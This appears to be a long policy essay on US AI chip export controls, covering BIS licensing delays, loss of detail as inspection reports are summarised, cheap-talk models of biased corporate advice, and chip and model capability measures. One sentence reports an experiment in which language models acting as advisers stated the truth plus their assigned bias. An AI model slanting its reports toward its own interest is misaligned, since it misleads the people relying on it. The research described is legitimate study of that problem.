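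Intelligence staff who want to see licence files face a different obstacle, commercial secrecy. Companies may fear that spy agencies will misuse the proprietary information they give BIS. Chung favours closer cooperation between BIS and the intelligence agencies, but would keep companies' compliance reports separate from intelligence work. BIS depends on those reports, and companies might disclose less without that separation. However, an analyst tracing a shell company might then not learn that an exporter had already reported it. The CIA has a non-voting seat on the licensing committees, which lets its staff see disputed applications but not the rest.

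### A smaller bureau under closer control

BIS was short of reviewers well before 2025. The number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023, according to GAO, while Export Administration, the unit that handles them, had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Overloaded reviewers have to skim some applications, and they will naturally choose the ones that look routine, including those that competent smugglers have written to look that way.

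Enforcement has a similar problem. Kessler told a House committee in July that his enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He asked for money to expand their unit from 299 positions to 669, but to add only 38 in Export Administration.

BIS then lost staff. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, cites federal personnel data showing that the bureau's headcount had fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024. Nearly a fifth of Export Administration's employees had left, including the director responsible for semiconductor licences. That share is below The Wire China's earlier figure of at least 30 percent for policy and licensing staff, but the two counts may cover different groups. Ten of the unit's twelve most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. New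 staff can read the old files but may not recognise a buyer that has returned under another name.

At the same time, senior officials took more control over individual licences. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler had insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and now had a computer system for doing so. Even if he does not read nearly every licence himself, this would be a large change, because his predecessors rarely weighed in on individual applications. Some of the sources added that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, often demanded the final word. A person familiar with the bureau's operations called that account false. In November 2026, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported that former officials had complained of "micromanaging".

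Controlling who may talk to whom (gatekeeping) can filter information before anyone writes it down. Two unnamed sources in Marine Link's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters report, said Kessler had urged staff to limit contact with companies and later asked them to enter all meetings on a spreadsheet. They also said staff had trouble getting his office's approval to attend meetings with other agencies. Kessler did not respond to Reuters. Limiting contact with companies is defensible because they have an interest in the outcome, but keeping staff out of meetings with other agencies is harder to justify, since Defense or Energy might correct a mistake by BIS there. BIS can also bypass those departments when it sends an is-informed letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said such letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency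 process as a licence.

### How much slower licensing became

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023 and 62 days in 2025. A 2026 letter to Lutnick and Kessler from Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, makes this comparison, as does the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the increase came before the current leadership took over. Warren's letter cites the same page of that report for another figure but omits the 60-day average. Her comparison is accurate but misleading about when the delays began.

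The official average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. Suppose an office completes 90 easy applications in 30 days each and leaves ten hard ones untouched for a year. It reports an average of 30 days until it finishes the hard ones, and then the average for all 100 rises to about 64 days. Some companies told the US-China Business Council that they had applications pending for one to two years, and the average does not include these.

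Exporters report much longer waits than BIS does. *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*, from House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, reports that 58 percent of respondents to one survey had review times averaging more than 180 days and 31 percent waited more than 300. CSIS, which describes the survey in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, cautions that the sample leans towards semiconductor exports. Companies with delayed applications also have more reason to answer the survey. The official average is probably the better guide to ordinary applications, and the survey is probably better for difficult ones involving chips.

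The administration's main reply is that licensing used to be too easy. A White House spokesman told Bloomberg that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping decisions" were over. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones between April and December 2025. At the Biden administration's rate, it would have granted about 390 in those nine months. The drop looks like a deliberate change of policy, and slower decisions may be justified if they are more careful.

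The bureau also points to a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025. The person familiar with its operations told Bloomberg that applications fell 15 percent from 2024 to 2025, and denied that closer control had caused a backlog. The shutdown explains some of the delay. Fewer applications would help explain why BIS processed only about 30,500 in 2025, compared with 37,943 in fiscal 2023, but not why the average application took longer.

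### How a queue filters

A bottleneck can change what decision-makers know even if everyone is trying to inform them. Reading the 30,500 applications processed in 2025 at ten minutes each would take one person about 5,080 hours, more than two years of full-time work. An official with a veto over nearly all of them must therefore rely on short descriptions and choose a few files to open.

That choice may depend on who complains. Several people told Bloomberg that when companies raised the delays with Kessler, he told them to just call him to get a licence approved. A large exporter with a Washington office will call, but a small maker of laboratory sensors may not know that it can. The caller also presents only one side of the case, because an Energy Department reviewer with doubts about the buyer is not on the call.

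Evidence also goes out of date while an application waits. A satisfactory inspection in January is a poor guide to a buyer that changed owners in June. The wait may also affect what staff report. If complicated cases wait longest, a licensing officer who wants a decision has a reason to leave out the complication. The official at the top would then see mostly simple cases and might conclude that BIS had few hard ones. There are no public reports of BIS staff doing this.

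Central review can also weaken the appeals process. Under the regulations, the under secretary decides licence appeals. If the under secretary has already vetoed an application, the same official decides the appeal.

Tullock's arithmetic also gives a reason for central review. An under secretary who opens the original file skips several handovers and sees caveats that might have been lost in a memo. This could well improve the assessment in a few dozen important cases a year, but it cannot work for thirty thousand.

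### One inspection, from the server hall to the Secretary

The Secretary of Commerce also oversees the census, the weather service and the patent office, and doesn't have time to read inspection reports, so someone has to summarize them. A good summary can be more accurate than the file, because an analyst who knows that an informant has often been wrong can give that informant's claims less weight. But any summary must leave its reader with roughly the estimate that the evidence supports, and the two forwarded field reports did not do that.

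In an invented case, an American firm has shipped 400 servers to a data-centre operator in Malaysia, and the operator now wants to buy more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends an officer to check on the first batch. Of the 1,840 real checks that BIS counted in fiscal 2025, only 54 came before shipment. The officer sees 312 servers in one hall and checks 40 serial numbers, all of which match. The manager says that the other 88 servers are in a second hall, which is closed for electrical work. The officer asks to return in a month.

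| Writer | Reader | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Officer in Malaysia | Enforcement analyst | Two pages with all the details above |
| Enforcement analyst | Licensing officer | "312 of 400 servers seen. Second hall closed. Return visit requested." |
| Licensing officer | Office director | "Check satisfactory so far; return visit pending." |
| Office director | Under secretary | "Recent check found no evidence of diversion." |
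| Under secretary | Secretary | "Buyer verified." |

Suppose officials believe that one in five buyers of this kind diverts chips. An inspector finds everything in place at 80 percent of honest buyers and 10 percent of diverting ones, who may have borrowed servers for the day. She finds one hall closed and the rest in order at 10 percent of honest buyers and 40 percent of diverting ones. If she reports a closed hall, the weight for diversion is 0.2 × 0.4 and the weight for honesty is 0.8 × 0.1. Both equal 0.08, so her report supports a 50 percent chance of diversion. A Secretary who reads "Buyer verified" will assume that she found everything in place. The weights are then 0.02 for diversion and 0.64 for honesty, which gives a 3 percent chance of diversion.

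Most of the loss here comes at the later levels, whereas Tullock's arithmetic spreads it evenly. The enforcement analyst cut two pages to a line without losing anything that affects the estimate. The licensing officer's "so far" and "pending" would still alert a careful reader. The office director removed both warnings and wrote a true sentence that reads as if the inspection were complete. The under secretary then turned an absence of evidence into a positive finding.

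The same report could have become too alarming. An office director who distrusted the operator might have written "Inspector could not get in to see 88 servers", which is also true. The under secretary might have shortened this to "Buyer refused inspection". If 30 percent of diverting buyers refuse an inspection and only 1 percent of honest ones do, the Secretary would estimate an 88 percent chance that the buyer was diverting.

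A more accurate line would be barely longer: "312 of 400 servers seen; even odds of diversion until inspector returns." Whether even that is enough depends on the decision. If the Secretary were deciding whether exports to Malaysia should need licences, one closed hall would matter little, and a count of results from many inspections would be more useful. For a decision on this buyer's next order, the closed hall is the most important fact in the report, and the Secretary can sensibly wait a month for the second visit. A Secretary who has read "Buyer verified" has no reason to wait. The second visit also starts to seem unnecessary, and a bureau with only 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad may well cancel it.

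## Advice from companies and others with a stake

Many of the people who give facts to export officials stand to gain or lose money from the officials' decisions, unlike an inspector who counts servers in Malaysia and earns the same whatever she finds.

Officials still need information from companies with a stake in the outcome. Nvidia knows who ordered its chips, how many they took and which customers later asked for technical help. An AI laboratory knows how much computing power it used to train a model, how the model performed in tests before release and what its paying users do with it. An agency could demand these records, but its staff would need to know which ones to ask for and how to interpret them. It could also recruit engineers from the industry if it could match their pay, though their knowledge of unreleased products would soon go out of date. Building independent expertise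 would take years, while the regulations allow 90 days to decide on a licence application.

### What a biased adviser can credibly say

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied cheap talk between an expert who knows a figure and a decision-maker who does not, when the two want somewhat different things. They showed that the expert cannot credibly report the exact figure and can at best say which of several ranges it falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in one of the proofs and repaired it, so the theorem stands.

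Suppose an official has to set a quota of AI chips for a country. The safe quota is equally likely to be any number from zero to 100,000, and only a chipmaker knows it. The official wants to set the quota at the safe number. The chipmaker, which earns money on each chip, wants it 5,000 higher. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual quota and the one it wants, so large errors are much worse than small ones. If 100,000 chips is counted as 1, the chipmaker's bias, b, is 0.05.

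If the official believed exact figures, a chipmaker that knew the safe quota was 40,000 would say 45,000. An official who expected this would subtract 5,000, so the chipmaker would add 10,000, and the official could not trust any exact figure. A vaguer statement can be trusted because it is harder to exaggerate slightly. If the chipmaker may say only "low", "middle" or "high", exaggerating means moving up a whole range, which may produce a larger quota than even the chipmaker wants.

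The official sets the quota at the midpoint of whichever range the chipmaker reports. If the truth is at the boundary between two ranges, the chipmaker must be indifferent between the two quotas. Otherwise it would exaggerate or understate when the truth was close to the boundary. Its preferred quota at the boundary is the boundary plus b, so this must be halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range has length L₁ and the upper one L₂, the halfway point is the boundary plus (L₂ − L₁)/4. Therefore L₂ = L₁ + 4b, and each range is 4b longer than the one below it.

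The N ranges together fill the scale from 0 to 1, so N × L₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. The length of the first range, L₁, must be positive, so N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. With b = 0.05, this quantity is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the official can believe at most three different messages. With three ranges, the cut points are near 0.13 and 0.47.

If the chipmaker reports "low", meaning a safe quota below about 13,300 chips, the official sets the quota at 6,700. A report of "middle" leads to a quota of 30,000, and "high" leads to 73,300. A chipmaker that knows the safe quota is 13,300 would like 18,300. That is halfway between 6,700 and 30,000, so it gains nothing by claiming "middle".

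| Extra chips the company wants | Most messages the official can believe | Typical error in the quota |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 5,700 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 12,600 |
| 15,000 | 2 | 20,800 |
| 25,000 or more | 1 | 28,900 |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error. With only one message, the official learns nothing and sets the quota at 50,000 every time. Listening to an adviser who is biased toward 5,000 extra chips cuts the typical error by more than half, and the company benefits too. Crawford and Sobel proved, under some further assumptions, that before the expert learns the fact, both sides prefer the arrangement with the most messages.

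The range is also wider when the company's answer favors its own interest. "Low" narrows the safe quota to a range spanning 13,300 chips, while "high" leaves one spanning 53,300. An official therefore learns most when a company admits that only a small quota is safe. If a laboratory wanted 5,000 fewer chips exported, the official would instead learn most when it said that a large quota was safe.

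The model assumes a single conversation and an official who knows exactly how biased the adviser is. Real companies come back with new applications, so they benefit from a reputation for honesty. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, note that people in laboratory versions of the game do reveal less as interests diverge, but often reveal more than the theory predicts. In their own experiment, eight language models played the expert and usually stated the true number plus their bias. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it, but an official can't count on a company's lobbyists to be so consistent.

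### Facts that an official can check

A company may also hold documents that it can show or withhold but not alter. Economists call this a persuasion game, and *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) reviews the theory. The theory's best-known argument is that a sceptical reader can force a company to disclose what it knows.

Suppose each chipmaker has an audit showing what share of its exported servers it can still locate, and every result from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If an official assumes that a silent company's result is the average, 50 percent, every company with a better result will publish it. Only companies below 50 percent then stay silent, so the official should assume 25. Companies above 25 percent now publish, the assumption drops to 12.5, and so on. Eventually only a company that cannot locate any of its servers has no reason to publish, so the official learns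 every company's result without ordering anyone to disclose it.

The argument fails if a company may have nothing to disclose. Suppose half the companies never did an audit, and the official cannot tell which. Silence then has an innocent explanation, and the process stops at about 41 percent. Companies with better results publish them, and those with worse results stay silent, as do the companies that never did an audit. The official's best estimate for any silent company is 41 percent, even if its audit found nothing. Trade secrets can also explain silence, because an honest company may keep a good result private to protect its customers' names.

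Readers may also be too trusting. In a simple disclosure game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*), players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many players who were told nothing were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. Licensing officers get little feedback, and may learn years later, or never, that a buyer passed its chips to someone else.

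Companies cannot disclose some of what officials most want to know, because it concerns the future. For example, a company can prove that its servers were in a warehouse in March, but it cannot prove that the buyer will keep them there until December.

Hearing from a rival adviser can help, depending on what the decision-maker knows and how far the advisers' interests conflict. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision-maker who understands the subject and the parties' motives may not need competing advisers. One who lacks that understanding can rely on competition if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, but competition alone is not generally enough. *A model of expertise* (2001) examined advice that can't be verified, known as cheap talk, and found that consulting a second expert after the first never helps if both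 are biased in the same direction and always helps if their biases are opposed. Nvidia and AMD both want to sell chips to China, so in that model an official who has heard from one learns nothing useful about the right quota from the other. An opponent of the sales would be a better second adviser, especially if each side could answer the other, since the paper found that rebuttals can sometimes bring out the whole truth.

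### Huang's statements on diversion

In May 2025, while Nvidia was lobbying against export restrictions, Jensen Huang told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He said that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a pocket or backpack. He added that customers wanted to keep buying Nvidia's products and so "monitor themselves very carefully".

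The head of a company seeking permission to export would probably have made the first statement whether or not chips were reaching China, so it should hardly have changed an official's estimate. The weight of the system can be checked, but it has little bearing on whether chips were being smuggled, because smugglers can hire freight companies too.

The Department of Justice's March 2026 announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes charges against a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025, and that a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went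 there between late April and mid-May 2025. One defendant is still a fugitive, and the law presumes all three innocent.

Four days after the Justice Department announced the charges, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They identified the manufacturer as Supermicro, an Nvidia customer, and asked Lutnick to determine whether statements by Nvidia's leaders about diversion were materially false or misleading, and whether those statements influenced licensing decisions. They also asked him to pause licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and Southeast Asian intermediaries until BIS had inspected the buyers in person.

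The senators argue that reporting available in May 2025 already contradicted Huang. Singapore was investigating possible fraud in shipments of Nvidia chips, Malaysia's imports of AI chips had risen more than 3,000 percent in a year, and The Wall Street Journal had described Chinese engineers arriving in Malaysia with hard drives. But a country that is building data centres would import many more chips even if it re-exported none. Engineers who bring data to Malaysia probably mean to use computers there, which may be a problem for the controls but isn't diversion of chips. The Singapore investigation is the strongest evidence of the three because it concerned where the chips went. It did not prove diversion, but it makes "no evidence" very hard to defend. Saying "We have not found any" would have been safer, but it would have been less useful to a company that wanted licences.

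Huang may still have believed what he said. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, in *US senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*, that it had been unaware of the scheme. It said that "strict compliance" was a top priority and that it gives no service or support to diverted systems, and it called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective". The indictment gives some support to the claim that Nvidia didn't know. It alleges that the defendants deceived the server manufacturer's own compliance staff by setting out thousands of non-working replicas for them to inspect, and Nvidia was one step further from the buyer. The indictment gives much less support to the claim about enforcement, since surveillance cameras allegedly recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto replicas before a Commerce Department inspection.

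The disclosure argument is also weakest when a company doesn't know the relevant facts. Many duties under the export regulations depend on what a seller knew, which gives sellers a reason to avoid finding out. BIS has issued guidance meant to remove that reason. The senators quote its warning that "self-blinding" does not protect a company from liability, and note that regulators would count it as an aggravating factor.

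Whether Huang misled any official is a separate question that the letter does not settle. He made these remarks to reporters, and although the senators say the remarks "potentially misled" officials, they cite no licence file or memo that relied on them. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) also presents this as a possibility. A finding of distortion would require evidence that an official accepted Huang's assurance over contrary information the government already held.

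Huang's later statements are harder to excuse. On 20 November 2025 he again denied that anyone was diverting chips, according to the title of a Bloomberg video. The same day, in *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the Justice Department announced charges against two Americans and two Chinese nationals for conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally. The charges had not been proven in court, but they were evidence of diversion.

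In June 2026, Warren wrote to Nvidia's general counsel and the chair of its board's audit committee, in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee also posted. She asked what records the audit committee had received to support the claim that there was "no evidence" of diversion. A sceptical reader in the disclosure argument would make the same request, because the records would make it possible to check the claim. Warren also cited Culper Research, which alleged that more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026 still depended on China. Culper is a short-seller, which profits when a company's share price falls, so its claim needs checking as much as Huang's.

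TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales* reports that later that month Huang declined to testify under oath before the Senate Banking Committee and instead offered its members a visit to Nvidia's headquarters. His statements would have been more informative under oath, because lying to Congress under oath is a crime. But executives have many reasons to avoid a hostile hearing, and TNW calls such refusals common in the industry, so his refusal is weak evidence of what Nvidia knew.

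### Laboratories, think tanks and officials

Some advice in favour of strict controls also comes from those who would profit from them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has publicly argued for tight limits on chip exports to China, citing national security. It also competes with Chinese laboratories that sell similar services for much less, and it needs chips that Chinese firms would otherwise bid for. These interests give it as much reason to emphasise smuggling as Nvidia has to play it down. They do not show that Anthropic is insincere, and its security argument may be right.

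Laboratories also have reasons to oppose some restrictions. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export some model weights, which are the laboratories' own product. When Alan Estevez asked OpenAI and Anthropic what made a chip good for AI, both firms knew the answer and would be affected by where he set the threshold. Similarly, a laboratory that accuses a Chinese rival of distillation (copying its model by training on the model's outputs) has usage records that outsiders cannot see, as well as a competitive interest in the accusation.

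Think tanks depend on donors. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose researchers developed much of the early case for chip controls, began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Chip companies also give money to Washington think tanks. A donor seldom needs to alter a finding, because it can choose which institutions and questions to fund. A leader can practise the same quiet selection. Published work is easier to check than a private briefing, however, because critics can follow its sources and repeat its calculations.

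Officials have interests too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, received ethics waivers in 2025 that let him advise the White House on AI while keeping some technology investments. Such a waiver requires a finding that the interest is not substantial enough to affect the integrity of the official's work. On the other side of the policy debate, Tarun Chhabra, who oversaw technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, later joined Anthropic. Neither fact shows that either man gave bad advice. Huang also has an official advisory role, as a member of the president's council on science and technology.

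The government also has money at stake. It takes a 15 percent cut of some chip sales to China (Brown 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*) and a 25 percent cut of H200 sales. Officials who assess the danger of these sales therefore work for a government that earns more if the sales go ahead.

### Whether an interest discredits advice

Huang met President Trump and then Republican senators on 3 December 2025 to discuss chip exports. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped the senators' meeting. He told reporters that Huang was not an "objective, credible source" on whether to sell chips to China, because he was already immensely rich and wanted more. The March letter took a similar line. It expressed concern that BIS could "no longer base licensing decisions on assurances from executives who have a financial stake". Spelled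 out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The adviser gains if the official accepts the claim.
2. An adviser who gains from a claim will make it whether or not it is true.
3. A claim that an adviser would make either way tells the official nothing.
4. So the official should disregard the claim.

The first premise is usually true of companies, but the size of the gain matters. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser who wants 5,000 extra chips is still worth hearing, but one who wants 25,000 extra is not. Careless assurances could also hurt Nvidia, because a government that stopped believing the company could suspend its licences. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who attended the meeting, was more generous about the company's motives. Asked whether its interests were fully aligned with national security, he said Nvidia knew it was an American company and recognised that export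 controls were important.

The second premise is too strong. It fits vague claims that no one can test, such as Huang's remark that customers watch themselves. It fits much less well when a lie would be easy to expose and would harm the liar. For example, a false statement on a licence application voids the licence. The premise also fails for admissions. If Nvidia reported that one of its large customers could not account for its servers, Nvidia's interest in selling would make the report more credible.

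The third premise is correct about a bare claim, but not about evidence that comes with it. A shipping record is no less informative because a seller produced it, provided that the official can verify it and asks what other records exist. A bare claim should leave the official's estimate unchanged. It would be a mistake to treat Huang's denial as a sign that diversion was happening, unless he was more likely to deny diversion if it was happening than if it was not.

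The argument is most persuasive about policy advice, which is what Kennedy was rejecting. Whether to sell chips to China depends partly on how much weight to give Nvidia's profits, and Huang is badly placed to judge that for the country. On matters of fact, his position helps with some questions but not others. He said in December that Chinese buyers would not accept degraded chips, which Nvidia should know from its customers and could document with orders and cancellations. He also said that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI, but that depends on what Chinese laboratories would have done with more chips, and Nvidia has no special knowledge of that. Nvidia's report to the government on Huawei falls in between, since Nvidia knows a great deal about making chips but sees Huawei's factories only from outside.

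If officials applied the argument consistently, they would have hardly anyone to ask. They would have to ignore Nvidia, the laboratories that oppose its sales, the short-seller, and think tanks with donors on either side. BIS would also lose most of the information in its licence files, since applicants supply it. A better proposal, made in the March letter, is to include commitments that independent auditors can check in future licences to Southeast Asian intermediaries, and to revoke a licence automatically if the buyer breaks them. Executives with a financial stake could still give assurances, but giving false ones would be riskier.

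A wealthy company can produce claims faster than officials can verify them. BIS has few enforcement officials abroad, and the alleged replicas show that even during a visit, inspectors may need a technician to switch the servers on. Officials could therefore begin with the claims that would change their decision if they proved false. Huang's statement about diversion would be among the first to check, and the weight of a Grace Blackwell system could be checked later.

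## Measures that stand in for capability

Even a claim that officials have checked can mislead them if it is based on the wrong measure. Officials want to know how much a chip would help a Chinese laboratory or the Chinese army, and how close Chinese models are to American ones. Nobody can measure either directly, so rules and briefings rely on proxies, which are easier to measure and usually rise and fall with the quantity that matters. A proxy can mislead even when everyone is honest, because engineers can design a chip to score just under a limit, and a measure that predicts one use of a chip well may predict another badly.

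### How the rules score a chip

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by their bit length. Nvidia's specifications list about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). The chip does twice as many 8-bit operations, 1,979 trillion per second, which gives the same score (1,979 × 8). Multiplying by bit length therefore stops a company from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different bit length.

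The H200 has the same processor but more and faster memory. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by a data-centre contractor, gives its 16-bit speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is also about 15,800. The H20, a cut-down version that Nvidia made for China, reaches only 148 trillion, so its TPP is 2,368.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern transistors. The H100's processor covers 814 square millimetres, giving a density of about 19. Without this second measure, a company could split a restricted chip into four small ones, each with a quarter of the TPP, and sell them as a set. Each small chip would still have the same density as the original.

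### Chips designed to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 on what BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so a fast link was a reasonable sign that a chip was meant for that work.

Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds for restriction. The company cut the speed of the link between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, left the total processing performance unchanged, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It did the same to the H100 to make the H800. Chinese buyers got the full arithmetic speed of the restricted chips, and their programmers could partly make up for the slower link by sending less data between chips.

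The October 2023 rule (Federal Register, 2023) replaced these tests with simpler ones based on TPP and density. It restricted any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its link speed, which caught both the A800 and the H800. Below that, the lowest limits were a TPP of 2,400 combined with a density of 1.6, and a TPP of 1,600 combined with a density of 3.2. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, falls just below the TPP in the first limit and the density in the second.

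| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 4,800 |

Nvidia deceived no one with these designs. BIS had published the limits, and Nvidia built what they allowed.

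### Why the H20 ran models so well

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP) but faster memory. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, matters most when a trained model is writing an answer. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read all the weights the model uses, but it does only about two operations with each.

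Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, each stored in one byte. For every token, the chip must read 70 gigabytes and do 140 billion operations. The H20 can read its memory fast enough for 57 tokens per second and do enough arithmetic for about 2,100, so one user gets 57. The H100 generates only 48 because it reads its memory more slowly, and its much faster arithmetic units are idle for even more of the time.

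The result changes when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once for all of them. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44, and with several hundred users it produces nearly seven times as many tokens. These figures omit the memory that each user's conversation takes up, and including it would favour the H20. The H100 is also far ahead in training, which depends heavily on arithmetic. An H20 was therefore worth between about a seventh of an H100 and slightly more than one, depending on how the buyer used it.

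In describing the new licensing policy, the forum post *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* calls the H200 "six times more powerful" than the H20. That is about right for TPP, but the H200's memory is only 20 percent faster. A briefing could accurately quote either figure alone, but the two figures would suggest very different decisions.

### The measures in the January 2026 rule

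The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added memory bandwidth to the test. Exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second can now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, explains that higher bandwidth also helps train larger models and use chips more efficiently. BIS counts all the memory a chip can reach, except memory reached over a link it already counts as interconnect bandwidth. Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule sets no limit on it.

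In 2026 BIS seems to have fitted these limits to chips already on sale. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* puts the MI325X at a TPP of about 20,800 and a bandwidth of about 6,000. In 2023, by contrast, Nvidia designed a chip to fit an earlier rule.

An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the specifications, and it must not profit from the export beyond its fee. These requirements are a good safeguard against false figures, but they can't show whether those are the right figures to ask for.

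The rule also limits quantity. The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped to American customers since its launch. If American customers had bought a million H200s, up to half a million could go to China. The cap suits the bureau's stated aim of keeping China's computing capacity from exceeding that of the United States, which is one of several. It is a poor guide to what the chips would let Chinese laboratories do, because the number allowed depends on how well the product sold in America. IAPS argues that even exports within the cap would "dramatically improve China's capabilities".

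### What "months behind" can mean

A model has no specification comparable to TPP, so officials and journalists usually state its capability as a gap in months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two such gaps. The backward-looking gap is the time since American models first performed as well as the best Chinese model does today. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model.

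In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and scaling01 calculated how far behind it was on two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates a single underlying ability from many benchmarks. scaling01 also projected from national trends that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after that model's launch. An adviser could therefore defend telling an official that China was six weeks, five months or eleven months behind. The last two figures are less certain because scaling01 had to estimate the index scores of both K3 and Mythos Preview.

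These gaps also depend on release dates, and companies don't release models as soon as they have them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. If American companies hold their models back longer than Chinese ones do, public release dates understate the American lead.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell from 9 percent in May 2026 to 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave around 3 percent in October. A reader can infer little about the gap in time from a percentage without knowing how fast scores are rising. The percentage gap also shrinks when a test becomes too easy, because the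 leader cannot score above 100.

Even converting points to months is uncertain. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. In early 2026, it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones and found an average gap of 8 points and a lag of four months. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. The best models may have been improving faster than the long-run trend, in which case 8 points would represent less time.

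### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, has published some of the most detailed comparisons. It is part of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. In September 2025, NIST announced that CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security (NIST, 2025).

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, on eight benchmarks. The model solved 93 percent of the problems in a student mathematics contest, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5, but only 40 percent of a set of hacking challenges, where GPT-5 solved 74 percent. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release. It ranked much lower by use, with a tenth of the downloads that DeepSeek's R1 had received after a month. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because they miss people who use a model through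 a website or a cloud service.

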